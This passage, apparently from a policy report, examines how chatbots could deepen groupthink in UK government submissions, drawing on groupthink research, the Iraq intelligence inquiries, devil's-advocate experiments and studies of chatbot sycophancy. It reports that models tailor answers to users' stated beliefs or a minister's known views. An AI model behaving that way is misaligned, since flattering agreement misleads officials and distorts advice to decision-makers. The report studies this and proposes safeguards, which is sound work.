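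The evidence that cohesion contributes to groupthink is especially weak, though Janis considered it an essential condition. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) cites a combined analysis of nine laboratory studies that found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. In one experiment, members of cohesive groups held back less information than those in other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to contradict someone they know. Defenders of the theory reply that telling students they will get along does not create the loyalty found in a president's inner circle.

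The evidence on leadership is better. In several experiments, groups whose leaders pressed for their own solution mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer options. When Carrie Leana gave student teams a business problem, those with directive leaders tended to adopt whatever solution the leader announced early on, although members privately agreed with it less. Aldag and Fuller object that the link is partly true by definition, since a leader who does not allow open discussion will get less of it. The objection is fair, but the finding is no less useful to a department whose minister has already announced a solution.

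Leana's result also suggests that a chatbot could change whether officials keep their private doubts. If officials go along with a plan they doubt, one of them may still voice that doubt eventually. A chatbot that agrees with the plan might persuade them that they were wrong to doubt it, leaving them with no objection to raise.

Methodical procedures and accountability seem to reduce groupthink. A reanalysis of ten historical decisions found that faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, while cohesion and stress were not. In one experiment, where people played prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot, those who expected to answer for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A later experiment found similar effects only in groups of men. These findings modestly support clearance,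 particularly the rule that a submission must name the official who cleared it.

Esser thought it was too early to say whether Janis's theory of groupthink was valid. Aldag, writing 24 years later, sees little reason to keep the theory, but doesn't mind people using "groupthink" to mean relying too much on agreement, as long as they don't think this validates the rest of Janis's model.

### Inquiries into the Iraq weapons intelligence

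In July 2004 the US Senate Intelligence Committee reported on why American agencies had believed that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It named Janis and blamed "group think", citing four signs of it: analysts considered few alternatives, gathered information selectively, conformed or withheld criticism under pressure, and rationalised collectively. Janis would not have considered four signs enough to diagnose groupthink, but the failures that the committee documented matter more than whether the term applies.

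The presumption that the weapons existed shaped the questions agencies asked. They told those collecting intelligence from human sources to find out where Iraq was hiding its weapons and how much it was producing, but not whether it had any. Analysts assumed that sources who denied the programmes were lying or ignorant. When international inspectors found that Iraq's aluminium tubes were consistent with its claim to be building artillery rockets, the CIA replied that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

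The agencies did not use the red teams and devil's advocates they had for challenging such assumptions. They also prepared their main assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, in under three weeks instead of the typical three to six months. Its managers skipped the usual review by outside experts. One manager told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

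The CIA asked contractors to examine the tubes, but they spent only one day on the work, used only information the CIA gave them and did not question the agencies about their analysis. The committee counted this as rationalisation, not a challenge. A department would repeat the mistake if it asked a second official to review a submission using only the chatbot's summary of the evidence.

Several assessments also relied on earlier ones without carrying forward their uncertainties. In the estimate, analysts judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and might have stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons of chemical agent. That judgement depended largely on another, that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in early 2002, which depended largely on sightings of a particular kind of tanker truck. Managers often approved such work without reading the raw reports, and they shared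 their analysts' presumption.

The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration. A group can therefore converge on an error without anyone demanding it. Agencies could record their disagreement in footnotes, and this safeguard worked to some extent. The Air Force, which had reached its own view of the evidence, used a footnote to say that Iraq's small drones were more likely to have missions other than delivering biological weapons. The committee judged the footnote more accurate than the main text.

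Britain's Butler Review, which reported days later, also identified groupthink, according to a paper by the security think tank BASIC. RFE/RL (2004) reported that Butler found much of the British intelligence unreliable and some of it from untried agents. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed intelligence for ministers, had warned about the limits of the intelligence, but the government's public dossier of September 2002 left those warnings out.

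Sir John Chilcot's 2016 statement on the findings of the Iraq Inquiry described an "ingrained belief" among British policy and intelligence officials that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capabilities. A writer for The Conversation thought that Chilcot seemed to be implying a form of groupthink. Chilcot's milder phrase has the advantage of describing what officials believed without claiming that a wish for unanimity made them believe it. The inquiry found that experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff had no opportunity to challenge the intelligence, and that nobody told the Joint Intelligence Committee this.

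The Institute for Government questioned whether it was so odd to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, given that Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before and hidden them, and that good intelligence on Iraq was hard to get. If the belief was reasonable, many capable people may have been wrong together because they had the same poor evidence. This is closer to what might happen in a department where everyone uses one chatbot, since officials who have read the same summary could share its errors even if they are not afraid of one another or especially loyal.

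### Yes men

Agreement can also be a rational response to the way managers judge their staff. The economist Canice Prendergast modelled this in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), which Robin Hanson explains plainly in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*. A manager has a rough estimate of some quantity, such as how far a charge would reduce missed appointments, and a subordinate can work to produce a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the manager can judge the subordinate's estimate only by how close it comes to the manager's own.

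Judging officials by how close they come to the manager's own estimate makes some sense, because both are trying to find the true figure and careful work will usually land nearer the manager's estimate than careless work. But suppose the manager privately expects a fall of 20 percent and the official's analysis suggests 8. An official who finds out about the 20 will look better by reporting 14 than by reporting 8. The manager then rewards the official for concealing what the analysis found, despite sincerely wanting the truth. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest, and that the problem is likely to move decisions up the hierarchy.

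Hanson objects that managers in this model ought to hide their opinions until the last moment, whereas real managers with yes men usually advertise theirs. He suggests this is because their own superiors think less of a manager whose staff disagree. Ministers can hardly hide their opinions, since they have often campaigned on them. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that employees competing for promotion become yes men when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little further information arrives. Both conditions hold when a minister is pursuing a manifesto promise whose effects will take years to measure.

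In preference training, when the people judging cannot check answers for accuracy, an answer that matches their beliefs has the same advantage as the official's 14.

The comparison fails in important ways. Prendergast's subordinate has a better estimate and distorts it to earn more. A chatbot earns nothing from the official using it, because it was trained earlier on other people's judgments. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested did not seem to seek the user's approval, and those that Yang and colleagues tested were already sycophantic before preference training.

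The remedies also differ, because a department cannot undo a chatbot's training the way a firm can change its pay scheme. It can, however, follow Hanson's advice to managers and conceal the minister's opinion by leaving it out of the prompt. An official who has worked for a minister for a year will know the minister's opinion anyway, but a chatbot in a new conversation relies mostly on the prompt. Leaving the opinion out will work less well for a famous minister named in the prompt, because the model may have learned that minister's views from its training text.

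A chatbot's sycophancy can also add to that of the officials who use it. In the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, according to the political scientist Paul 't Hart, American officials complied in advance with what they thought President Reagan wanted. An official inclined to do the same for a health minister no longer has to construct the supporting case, because a chatbot can supply one in seconds. That case may look like independent confirmation to the official and everyone else who reads it.

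### Entrenched disagreement and false consensus

Chatbots could weaken a group's scrutiny by confirming what each member already thinks, so that people who disagree come to the meeting more confident in their views. They could also give everyone similar answers, so that people agree without having checked anything independently. These two problems would need different remedies, and a department that guards against one may encourage the other.

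Entrenchment is more likely between departments. A health official who favours the charge and a Treasury official who doubts it will cover its costs would reveal opposite preferences in their prompts, and a sycophantic chatbot would strengthen both. That need not be bad for the minister, who at least hears two cases, but it does harm if neither official will then give way to a good argument. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies made people in personal disputes more certain they were right, so the risk is real, though officials have less pride at stake in a cost estimate.

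False consensus is the greater danger inside one department, because officials there reveal the same minister's preference in their prompts. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials may appear to agree only because they prompt chatbots in similar ways, with their institution's assumptions built into the questions. It bases this warning on earlier research and did not test it on a team. Unrecorded use would make the problem worse, because officials would not know to discount a colleague's agreement that came from the same tool.

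In the most relevant experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot brought people who started on opposite sides closer together rather than entrenching their views. This could be good for a group if both people moved closer because they learned the same relevant facts, but bad if the chatbot left the same fact out of both conversations, since they also lost the disagreement that might have led one of them to look for it. The experiment measured individual decisions, so it cannot show which effect would matter more in a meeting.

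Older research on groups offers a way to test whether chatbot users still contribute their own knowledge to discussions or mostly discuss what the chatbot told them. In three of the experiments that Esser reviews, each member received some facts that nobody else had, and observers counted how many of those facts came up in discussion. Researchers could repeat this with teams that use no chatbot, teams that share one and teams whose members use different ones.

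### Five officials who count as one and a half

A simple formula shows how much a group loses when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* officials each estimate the effect of the charge, and each estimate equals the truth plus an error with variance σ². If the errors of any two officials have correlation *r*, the variance of the average estimate is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of *m* fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is really worth:

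m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five officials whose judgments have a correlation (r) of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent officials. Adding people hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

| Correlation of errors | Five officials count as | Twenty officials count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
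| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The formula assumes that the officials are equally accurate, that the errors of every pair are equally correlated and that the group gives each opinion the same weight. It concerns only errors, so five officials who agree because they are all right have lost nothing. The formula also leaves out consistent bias. If every official's summary overstates the benefit of the charge by five percentage points, the average of a thousand such summaries will too.

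Nobody has measured *r* for officials, with or without chatbots, and 0.6 is only an illustration. Officials in one team read the same reports and talk to the same people, so their opinions would be correlated even without chatbots. If that correlation is already 0.3, five officials are equivalent to 2.3 independent opinions, and a shared chatbot that raises it to 0.6 reduces that number to 1.5.

A good enough chatbot could make up for this by making each official more accurate. In the same example, the group is as accurate as it would be without the chatbot if the chatbot cuts each official's typical error by about a fifth. That seems achievable when a team new to hospital appointments needs to know what other countries have tried. It seems much less likely when the team needs to forecast how a charge would interact with a new reminder system, given how badly models did on pairs of climate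 policies.

Clearing a draft is more like searching for something missing than averaging estimates, and convergence can do more harm in a search. Suppose each of five readers has a 30 percent chance of knowing about the study in which charges deterred poorer patients. If they learned the subject separately, the chance that at least one of them knows about it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If they all learned the subject from one summary, which has a 30 percent chance of including the study, the chance stays at 30 percent however many of them read the draft.

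Buying different chatbots for different teams would help with errors peculiar to one model, but less with sycophancy, because several models can all favour the same minister's view. A department that wants independent reviews also has to vary what reviewers know about the minister's preference, or at least what they tell the chatbot about it.

Premise 4 is therefore most plausible when everyone who clears a submission works for the same minister and relies on the same summary. It is less plausible when the draft also goes to people with their own evidence, such as hospital managers who have tried to collect charges or a finance team with its own figures. Most submissions probably have both kinds of reader. Specialists will tend to restore missing findings from their own field, so findings that belong to no particular team are the most likely to stay missing.

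### Testing a doubt in private

A chatbot may also help a group that agrees too easily. Psychologists have studied what Richard Schanck called pluralistic ignorance since the 1930s. Each person who disagrees with a plan believes they are the only one and keeps quiet. A junior official who suspects that a proposed charge will cost more than it raises may not want to say so in front of a director. The official can first ask a chatbot whether the objection is a beginner's mistake, and work out the figures before anyone else hears about it.

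Here sycophancy might be useful. An official who writes "I'm worried this will lose money" has signalled doubt about the minister's plan, so a chatbot that tends to agree with the user will tend to strengthen the worry. Some of the doubts it encourages will be mistaken, but a mistaken objection usually leads to one awkward conversation, which does a department less harm than a failed policy. The effect could reverse if the prompt also says that the note is for the minister who announced the charge, much as some of Fu and colleagues' models followed a user's politics over the user's stated opinion.

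Janis recommended that members of a group discuss its deliberations with trusted associates and report their reactions back. The group benefits from the reporting back, which a private chatbot makes easier to skip. An official who might once have taken a worry about cost to a colleague in finance can now settle it alone with a chatbot's plausible paragraph about expected savings, and the colleague never learns that anyone was worried. If the chatbot instead confirms the worry, the official still has to raise it in a meeting where a director has already spoken.

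## Required counterarguments and red-team prompts

If colleagues won't reliably supply the case against a favoured option, a department can require someone to write it. Devil's advocacy means assigning one member of a group to argue against the option the group favours. It is meant for groups in which nobody disagrees, or nobody admits to it. A red team is a separate group that looks for ways a plan could fail or be wrong, and is meant to catch assumptions shared by everyone who worked on it. "Consider the opposite" is an instruction to imagine that the reverse of what you believe is true. One person can follow it without an opponent, because it is meant to address people's tendency to seldom try imagining that they are wrong.

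All of these are easy to turn into prompts. An official working on charges for missed appointments can ask a chatbot to argue against the charge, to act as a red team and list the ways the scheme could fail, or to suppose that missed appointments rose after the charge came in and explain why. Researchers studied people using these methods for decades before chatbots could, and found that the results depend a good deal on whether the critic believes the criticism.

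### Assigned critics and sincere ones

The early experiments favoured assigning a critic. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups to make a strategic decision in the laboratory. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also argues for a rival plan, and the rest talked until they agreed. Both kinds of structured argument led to better recommendations than consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to keep working together. *Experiential effects of dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found much the same among fast-advancing middle managers, who also improved with practice. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989)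 offered an explanation. Groups that used structured argument did better than the average of their own members, so they seem to have used what individuals knew.

Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy in 1990 and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Roberto (2012) describes a later experiment that comes closer to the problem of a missing study. Groups tried to solve a mystery in which each member held some clues that nobody else had. Groups with one member assigned to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning did much better than groups without such a member.

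The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that playing a role could have the same effect as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of the experiments that followed. In the earlier one, begun in 1998, four people sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages they read were scripted, and in them one supposed member of the group argued for a much higher sum. Some participants saw this person argue from their own opinion, while others saw the same arguments made after the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

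Participants who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the case. Those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their original view, so an exercise meant to open their minds had apparently given them practice in rebuttal.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that a sincere dissenter led people to find significantly more or better solutions to a management problem, but a devil's advocate using the same script did not. To test whether people discount an advocate who may not believe the argument, they varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. One group didn't know it, one knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, and one knew that the advocate believed every argument. The advocate made no significant difference in any of these groups. Asking someone to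 play the role seems to have cancelled the benefit, even when they would have said the same things anyway. Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can change the mind of a person who is playing a part, so the others stop engaging with the argument.

Two German experiments support the same conclusion, though less starkly. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and having a member who really preferred another option reduced this more than devil's advocacy did. The groups' confidence partly explained the result, which is relevant to chatbots because agreeable answers have made people more certain in other settings. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups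 divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. Groups persisted less with a losing alternative when they contained real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. This suggests that a formal role helps people who already disagree to say so.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Nemeth held the arguments constant to isolate sincerity, so the advocate could not contribute anything that the sincere dissenter lacked. In Roberto's mystery, the group was missing facts that someone in the room could supply, and the assigned critic helped. A critic can help by bringing in missing material or by making people doubt themselves, and an assigned critic is probably much better at the first. That would be enough for a submission that has lost the study on poorer patients, but not for a team that has the study and has decided to discount it.

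"Consider the opposite" is aimed at that team. In one experiment in *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), people with strong views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This corrected their bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. An official can do the same with the study on poorer patients by asking whether its small sample would have seemed so troubling if it had found that charges deterred nobody. Guidance that only tells staff to check for bias resembles the less effective instruction.

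### Red-team requirements in government

American law has required something like this of intelligence agencies since December 2004, five months after the Senate committee reported on the errors about Iraq. Section 1017 of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis, "as appropriate". Under a neighbouring section, as it stands in the U.S. Code, reviewers check whether intelligence reports include alternative analyses where appropriate, and the agencies' staff answer an annual survey on analytic objectivity. The word "appropriate" in both sections gives managers a lot of discretion, and an agency will see the least need for an alternative analysis when it feels sure of its conclusion, which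 is when it most needs one.

The American system is better at showing disagreement to decision-makers, through dissenting footnotes such as the Air Force's on Iraqi drones. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, readers still take the conclusions as the official position. A British submission has no standard place for a team to record its dissent.

The Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) replaced an earlier guide about independent red teams. The new edition promotes a "red team mindset", in which individuals and teams use red-teaming techniques in their everyday work. The ministry offers it to civilians too, and the UK Government's *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021) recommends it to all departments. The UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook*, a notice promoting the same guide, still defines red teaming as the independent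 use of such techniques. Independence is hard to keep when people criticise their own plans. The ministry does have a standing team, the Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which advises the defence secretary separately and tests strategies before anyone carries them out. Modern Civil Service's *Skills wargaming and red teaming how the MOD is challenging defence thinking* (2023) connects this work to Chilcot's findings on Iraq.

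The strongest official case for outside critics comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024. The Inquiry identified three points on which officials, experts and ministers had agreed and been wrong. They believed that the UK was well prepared, that preparing for influenza would do for any pandemic, and that they did not need to examine in advance how well measures such as lockdowns would work. Many witnesses, including the former prime minister David Cameron, blamed groupthink, while two expressly rejected that explanation. The Inquiry used the word to describe an outcome that still needed explaining, which is about as much as the research on groupthink supports.

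The Inquiry recommended that all four UK governments use red teams to challenge their advice on preparing for major emergencies, and that the members come from outside government and the civil service. It reasoned that outsiders don't share the institution's received wisdom and can ask awkward questions without fearing for their careers. It also wanted each team to include both people who knew the subject and good critical thinkers who didn't.

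In January 2025 the UK Government agreed that red teams were effective. It promised to strengthen its central red-teaming capability and to make clear when departments should use it. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) pointed out that the government did not mention bringing in red teams from outside. The government also planned eight standing groups of experts, with independent chairs, to challenge its risk assessments. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) reported that five of the eight existed by summer 2025. A red-teaming pilot was due that autumn, and a wider service, led by the Government Office for Science, in autumn 2026. Departments could call on the service case by case, so the people whose plans need testing would decide whether to use it. Scottish ministers had promised to work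 out by July 2025 how they might use red teams. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) describes continuing work with the UK Government and a series of workshops.

Very little is known about whether required counterarguments or red teaming improve decisions. The UK Government counted more than 680 civil servants who had taken crisis training that covers red teaming. The figures on red teams all cover people trained, groups formed or exercises planned, and none covers plans that changed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's best example of challenge involved no red team. During a pandemic exercise in 2016, officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives. Hunt refused, and officials then wrote new rules on how such decisions should be made. The Inquiry thought that Hunt's lack of expertise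 had helped.

These requirements also cover intelligence, defence and emergencies. A charge for missed appointments would fall outside all of them.

### Chatbots as critics

A chatbot meets only one of the Inquiry's two conditions. It has no career to protect and will criticise a permanent secretary's plan as readily as a trainee's. But it isn't an outsider if it drafted the submission it is criticising, or if the prompt gives it the department's view of the problem. The Inquiry heard that one group of behavioural scientists had little say in what it examined. Whoever writes a chatbot's prompt similarly decides what the chatbot examines. If the prompt asks only about risks to the timetable, the chatbot won't point out that the charge costs more to collect than it raises.

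*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang et al., 2024) reports an early experiment in which groups made decisions with advice from an AI model while a separate language model played devil's advocate. In some groups the devil's advocate objected to the AI's recommendation, and in others to the majority's opinion. Objecting to the AI's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI only when it was right. If this holds for drafting, an official should have the critic challenge the chatbot's summary of the evidence as well as the minister's policy. The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so we can infer little from the size of the effect now.

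In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Soohwan Lee and colleagues (2025) added a chatbot that made counterarguments to 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. Members, especially the junior ones, were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome. In contrast, Schweiger and colleagues found that human advocates improved decisions but made people less happy with them. People may prefer the chatbot because it is a more pleasant opponent than a colleague or because it is easier to ignore, and the satisfaction ratings don't show which.

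The better reason to use an artificial critic is the material it provides. Even the sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment probably gave users facts they hadn't considered.

The AI Knowledge Hub's prompt library already offers British officials a template called "Challenge your ideas and approach", which it says "transforms the AI into a critical thinking ally". According to the APS Academy, professionals in the relevant subjects have reviewed and approved the prompts marked "Verified". The challenge template lacks this mark, but a briefing template meant to summarise "the key benefits of a programme" for senior stakeholders has it. Such a summary is useful, but relying on the mark will steer officials towards the case in favour.

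### Can the critic tell a good plan from a bad one?

The main objection to all such prompts is that a chatbot told to criticise may also be complying, finding faults in sound and unsound plans alike because the user asked for them. The results from the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested make this more than a theoretical worry. If a model can argue either side with nearly full force, the strength of its criticism is no evidence that the plan is bad.

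Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that one submission in five has a serious fault. If the critic raises a serious objection to a share *h* of the faulty submissions and a share *f* of the sound ones, the chance that a submission it objects to is really faulty is

0.2*h* / (0.2*h* + 0.8*f*)

| Critic | Objects to faulty submissions | Objects to sound submissions | Chance of a real fault after an objection |
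|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Objects to nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 21% |
| Discriminates fairly well | 80% | 20% | 50% |

An official learns almost nothing when the critic in the second row objects, however alarming the objection sounds. The critic in the third row misses more faults, but its objections are much more useful as warnings.

A department can test whether its critic distinguishes sound plans from flawed ones by giving it both. It would start with, say, thirty past submissions that specialists consider sound, and make a copy of each with one serious fault planted. One copy might omit a finding about poorer patients, and another the cost of collection. The critic reviews each version several times, each time in a new conversation with the same evidence attached. Someone who doesn't know which version is which then records whether the critic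 named the planted fault and how serious it rated its worst objection. If the ratings are the same for both versions, they don't show whether a plan is sound.

The comparison has to be within pairs, because sound plans also have weaknesses and an objection to one isn't necessarily a false alarm. The faults also need some care, because any model can point out that charges deter poor people, and it may raise this against both copies without detecting that one of them deals with it. A good critic would say that the complete version had addressed the problem, and perhaps question the answer, rather than repeat the objection as though the paragraph weren't there.

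A critic that fails the test can still be useful. If it lists eight objections to every plan, and one of them is usually the fault that matters, a patient official can pick it out. But the official can't treat the length or severity of the list as a verdict on the plan. Sorting through the objections also takes time, and after a few weeks most people would stop reading carefully at the third. Telling the critic that "no serious objection" is an acceptable answer is probably worthwhile, but the department should put that version of the prompt through the same test, since it may just make the critic lenient.

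### False balance, ritual and deletion

A compulsory counterargument can mislead a minister about how much doubt there is. If the evidence that text-message reminders work is strong but the form requires a paragraph against them, the drafter will write one, and a minister short of time may conclude that experts are divided. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, raised a similar concern with the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. He thought it unhelpful to present ministers with several competing scientific views during an emergency. The Inquiry responded that ministers should hear the debate beforehand, while there is time to question it. It did not object to consensus, provided that people had discussed the matter properly and remained open to challenge. The form should therefore require drafters to look for the strongest objection and report how strong it is, even if it is weak.

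The opposite problem is that officials can meet the requirement without seriously testing the policy. An official who wants the charge approved can ask for "some challenges", receive three mild ones about communications and staff training, and answer them convincingly, which makes the submission look tested. Nemeth's first experiment suggests that writing the rebuttals may also leave the official more convinced. A section headed "counterarguments considered" could then do more harm than no section, because it gives the senior official clearing the draft a reason to stop asking questions.

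A chatbot's criticism is also much easier to discard than a colleague's. An official can close the chat and run the prompt again, but a colleague who objects in a meeting will still be there next week. Suppose the chatbot mentions the cost of collection in 80 runs out of 100, and the runs are independent. An official who runs the prompt three times and keeps the mildest result has a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting a version that leaves the cost out. The official may do this in good faith, because the milder version will also seem more reasonable. If the department keeps all three results instead, the chance that at least one mentions the cost is over 99 percent (1 − 0.2³).

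Officials must remain free to reject bad objections, or submissions will fill up with them. As a safeguard, whoever rejects an objection should give a reason, and someone other than the drafter should be able to read both the objection and the reason.

### A requirement for the missed-appointments submission

A workable rule for the charge might start by requiring someone other than the drafter to run the critic. An analyst who hasn't worked on the policy opens a new conversation and describes the scheme without mentioning the minister or the announcement. The analyst attaches the draft submission and the full evidence review that the drafter's chatbot summarised. Attaching both is the most important part of the rule, because a critic given only the draft can challenge what is there but can't find the study on poorer patients. With both documents, it can also identify what the draft leaves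 out of the review.

The analyst runs the prompt three times, keeps every result, and checks that each objection rests on a real page of the review, since the critic may invent evidence as easily as the drafter's chatbot can. The analyst then talks to one person who actually doubts the scheme, perhaps a hospital manager who has tried to collect charges. The experiments support this conversation more strongly than any prompt. The critic's list may help by giving the manager something to correct.

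The analyst chooses no more than three objections from all this and puts them in writing. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth described a firm that requires a written memo against its own decision, which the writer must defend under questioning. The analyst should have to defend the objections in the same way. A chatbot can't take the analyst's place because it will defend or drop an objection depending on how the drafter pushes back.

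The drafter answers each objection by changing the draft, giving evidence against the objection, or admitting that it remains open. The official who clears the submission reads the objections and answers together. That official may overrule the analyst on which objection is strongest, but can't delete any of them.

The minister sees the strongest unresolved objection in the submission itself, since few ministers have time to read an annex. It needn't take much of the two pages. In this case it might read: "In the only study of this question, charges put poorer patients off booking. We propose to exempt people on benefits, but nobody has tested whether that solves the problem." If every objection has a good answer, one sentence can say so and name the most serious objection.

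The exercise would take the analyst perhaps half a day, which is too long to spend on every submission. The department could limit it to policies that the minister has already announced or is known to favour, because prompts about those policies are likely to contain a cue and colleagues are least likely to object to them. Some of these will be urgent. When a minister wants a recommendation by the afternoon, the analyst may have time to run the critic against the full review but not to find the hospital manager. The analyst should then state in the submission that nobody outside the team has challenged it, so that the minister can decide whether to wait a day.

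## Neutral questions, swap tests and records of use

An official can reword a prompt in a minute, whereas running a critic properly takes an analyst half a day. Rewording is also one of the few safeguards that researchers have tested.

### What "Ask Don't Tell" measured

For *Ask Don't Tell*, the AI Security Institute wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine, none with a settled answer. One asked whether shorter hospital stays after major surgery lead to better recovery. The researchers had a model turn each question into ten matching statements, half of which took the opposite side. Some statements just asserted the claim, while others began "I believe", "I am convinced" or "The user believes". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded ten times to each of the 440 questions and statements. Two models graded the responses from 0 to 15,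 adding up marks for excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, tailoring to the user's preferences and seeking approval.

Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among answers to statements, scores were lowest for bare assertions and highest for convictions, and they were higher for "I believe" than for "The user believes".

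Part of the gap follows from the scoring, because an answer can hardly agree too much with a question that states no view. The researchers also had statements on both sides of every question, but they graded the manner of each answer and did not check whether the conclusion changed with the side. On a 15-mark scale, 24 percentage points would be 3.6 marks, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

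The researchers then tried three remedies on the statements. On their statistical model's scale, where lower means less sycophantic, untreated statements scored 1.13. Telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic reduced this to 0.51, and telling it to turn the statement into a question before answering reduced it to 0.16. The best result, −0.55, came from having a separate model write the question, so that the answering model received only the question. Changing "I" to "the user" helped less than telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic.

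These tests used single, artificial prompts, none of them about policy, and newer models have since replaced all three. The rewriting was also imperfect. One rewritten question, "Do probiotics not meaningfully reduce IBS symptoms for most people?", still reveals the original view. An official who asks "Wouldn't a charge reduce missed appointments?" reveals a view in the same way.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested remedies on contested debating questions, which are closer to policy. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse. Giving models ten worked examples worked better. Each example addressed what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. At the highest level of user certainty, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means that a nudge from the user makes an answer about 25 times as likely. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already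 tended to answer against the user's suggestion, did so even more. The models could answer only yes or no, so the method's effect on a two-page summary is unknown.

### Rewriting one prompt

The British government has generally not addressed sycophancy, but Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) does. It describes an imaginary researcher who asks a chatbot to summarise findings that show one thing has a positive impact on another, gets the evidence he hoped for and passes it to decision-makers. But the toolkit is for teams introducing AI tools, so an official drafting a submission may never see it. The remedies it lists under quality assurance include training staff and testing the tool against people, but not rewording the question.

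The table rewrites a similar prompt about missed appointments. Each row makes one more change.

| Change | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | "The health secretary announced a £10 charge for missed appointments and is convinced it will work. Summarise the evidence that it is the best option." |
| Remove the preferred answer | "I'm briefing the health secretary. Using the attached review, which would reduce missed appointments most: a £10 charge, text reminders or no change?" |
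| Remove the reader's name | "Using the attached review, which would reduce missed appointments most: a £10 charge, text reminders or no change?" |
| Ask for criteria before a verdict | "List the criteria for comparing a £10 charge, text reminders and no change. Include running costs and who stops booking. Report every relevant finding in the attached review, with page numbers. Only then say which option does best on each criterion." |
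| Add the audience for the final draft | "Turn these findings into a one-page note for the health secretary, who announced the charge. Keep every finding, and don't make any of them sound more certain." |

Asking neutral questions has the most experimental support. The case for swap tests comes from Fu and colleagues, who found that models shifted their analysis when they were given only the user's politics. Swap tests matter most when the minister is well known.

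Asking for criteria first is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it. Its main advantage is that it helps the official spot gaps. If the chatbot lists running costs as a criterion but reports no finding on them, the official knows to look in the review. The official should also check the criteria against the policy's goals, because choosing only "appointments kept" partly determines the answer.

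The last prompt restores the cue, because a note for a minister has to suit its reader. The chatbot may then drop or soften findings, but the official has a short list to check the note against. Any later question about the evidence should go in a new conversation.

### How much context to give

Most advice on prompting recommends giving more context. LSE tells researchers that too little detail is a common error, and suggests imagining a colleague on their first day who needs the background and jargon explained. The British government's *Prompt Engineering* compares writing a prompt to ordering from a chef. Someone who asks for a vegetarian lasagne with spinach and mushrooms is more likely to get what they want than someone who asks for something tasty. But an official who asks for evidence shouldn't specify the conclusion they want it to support.

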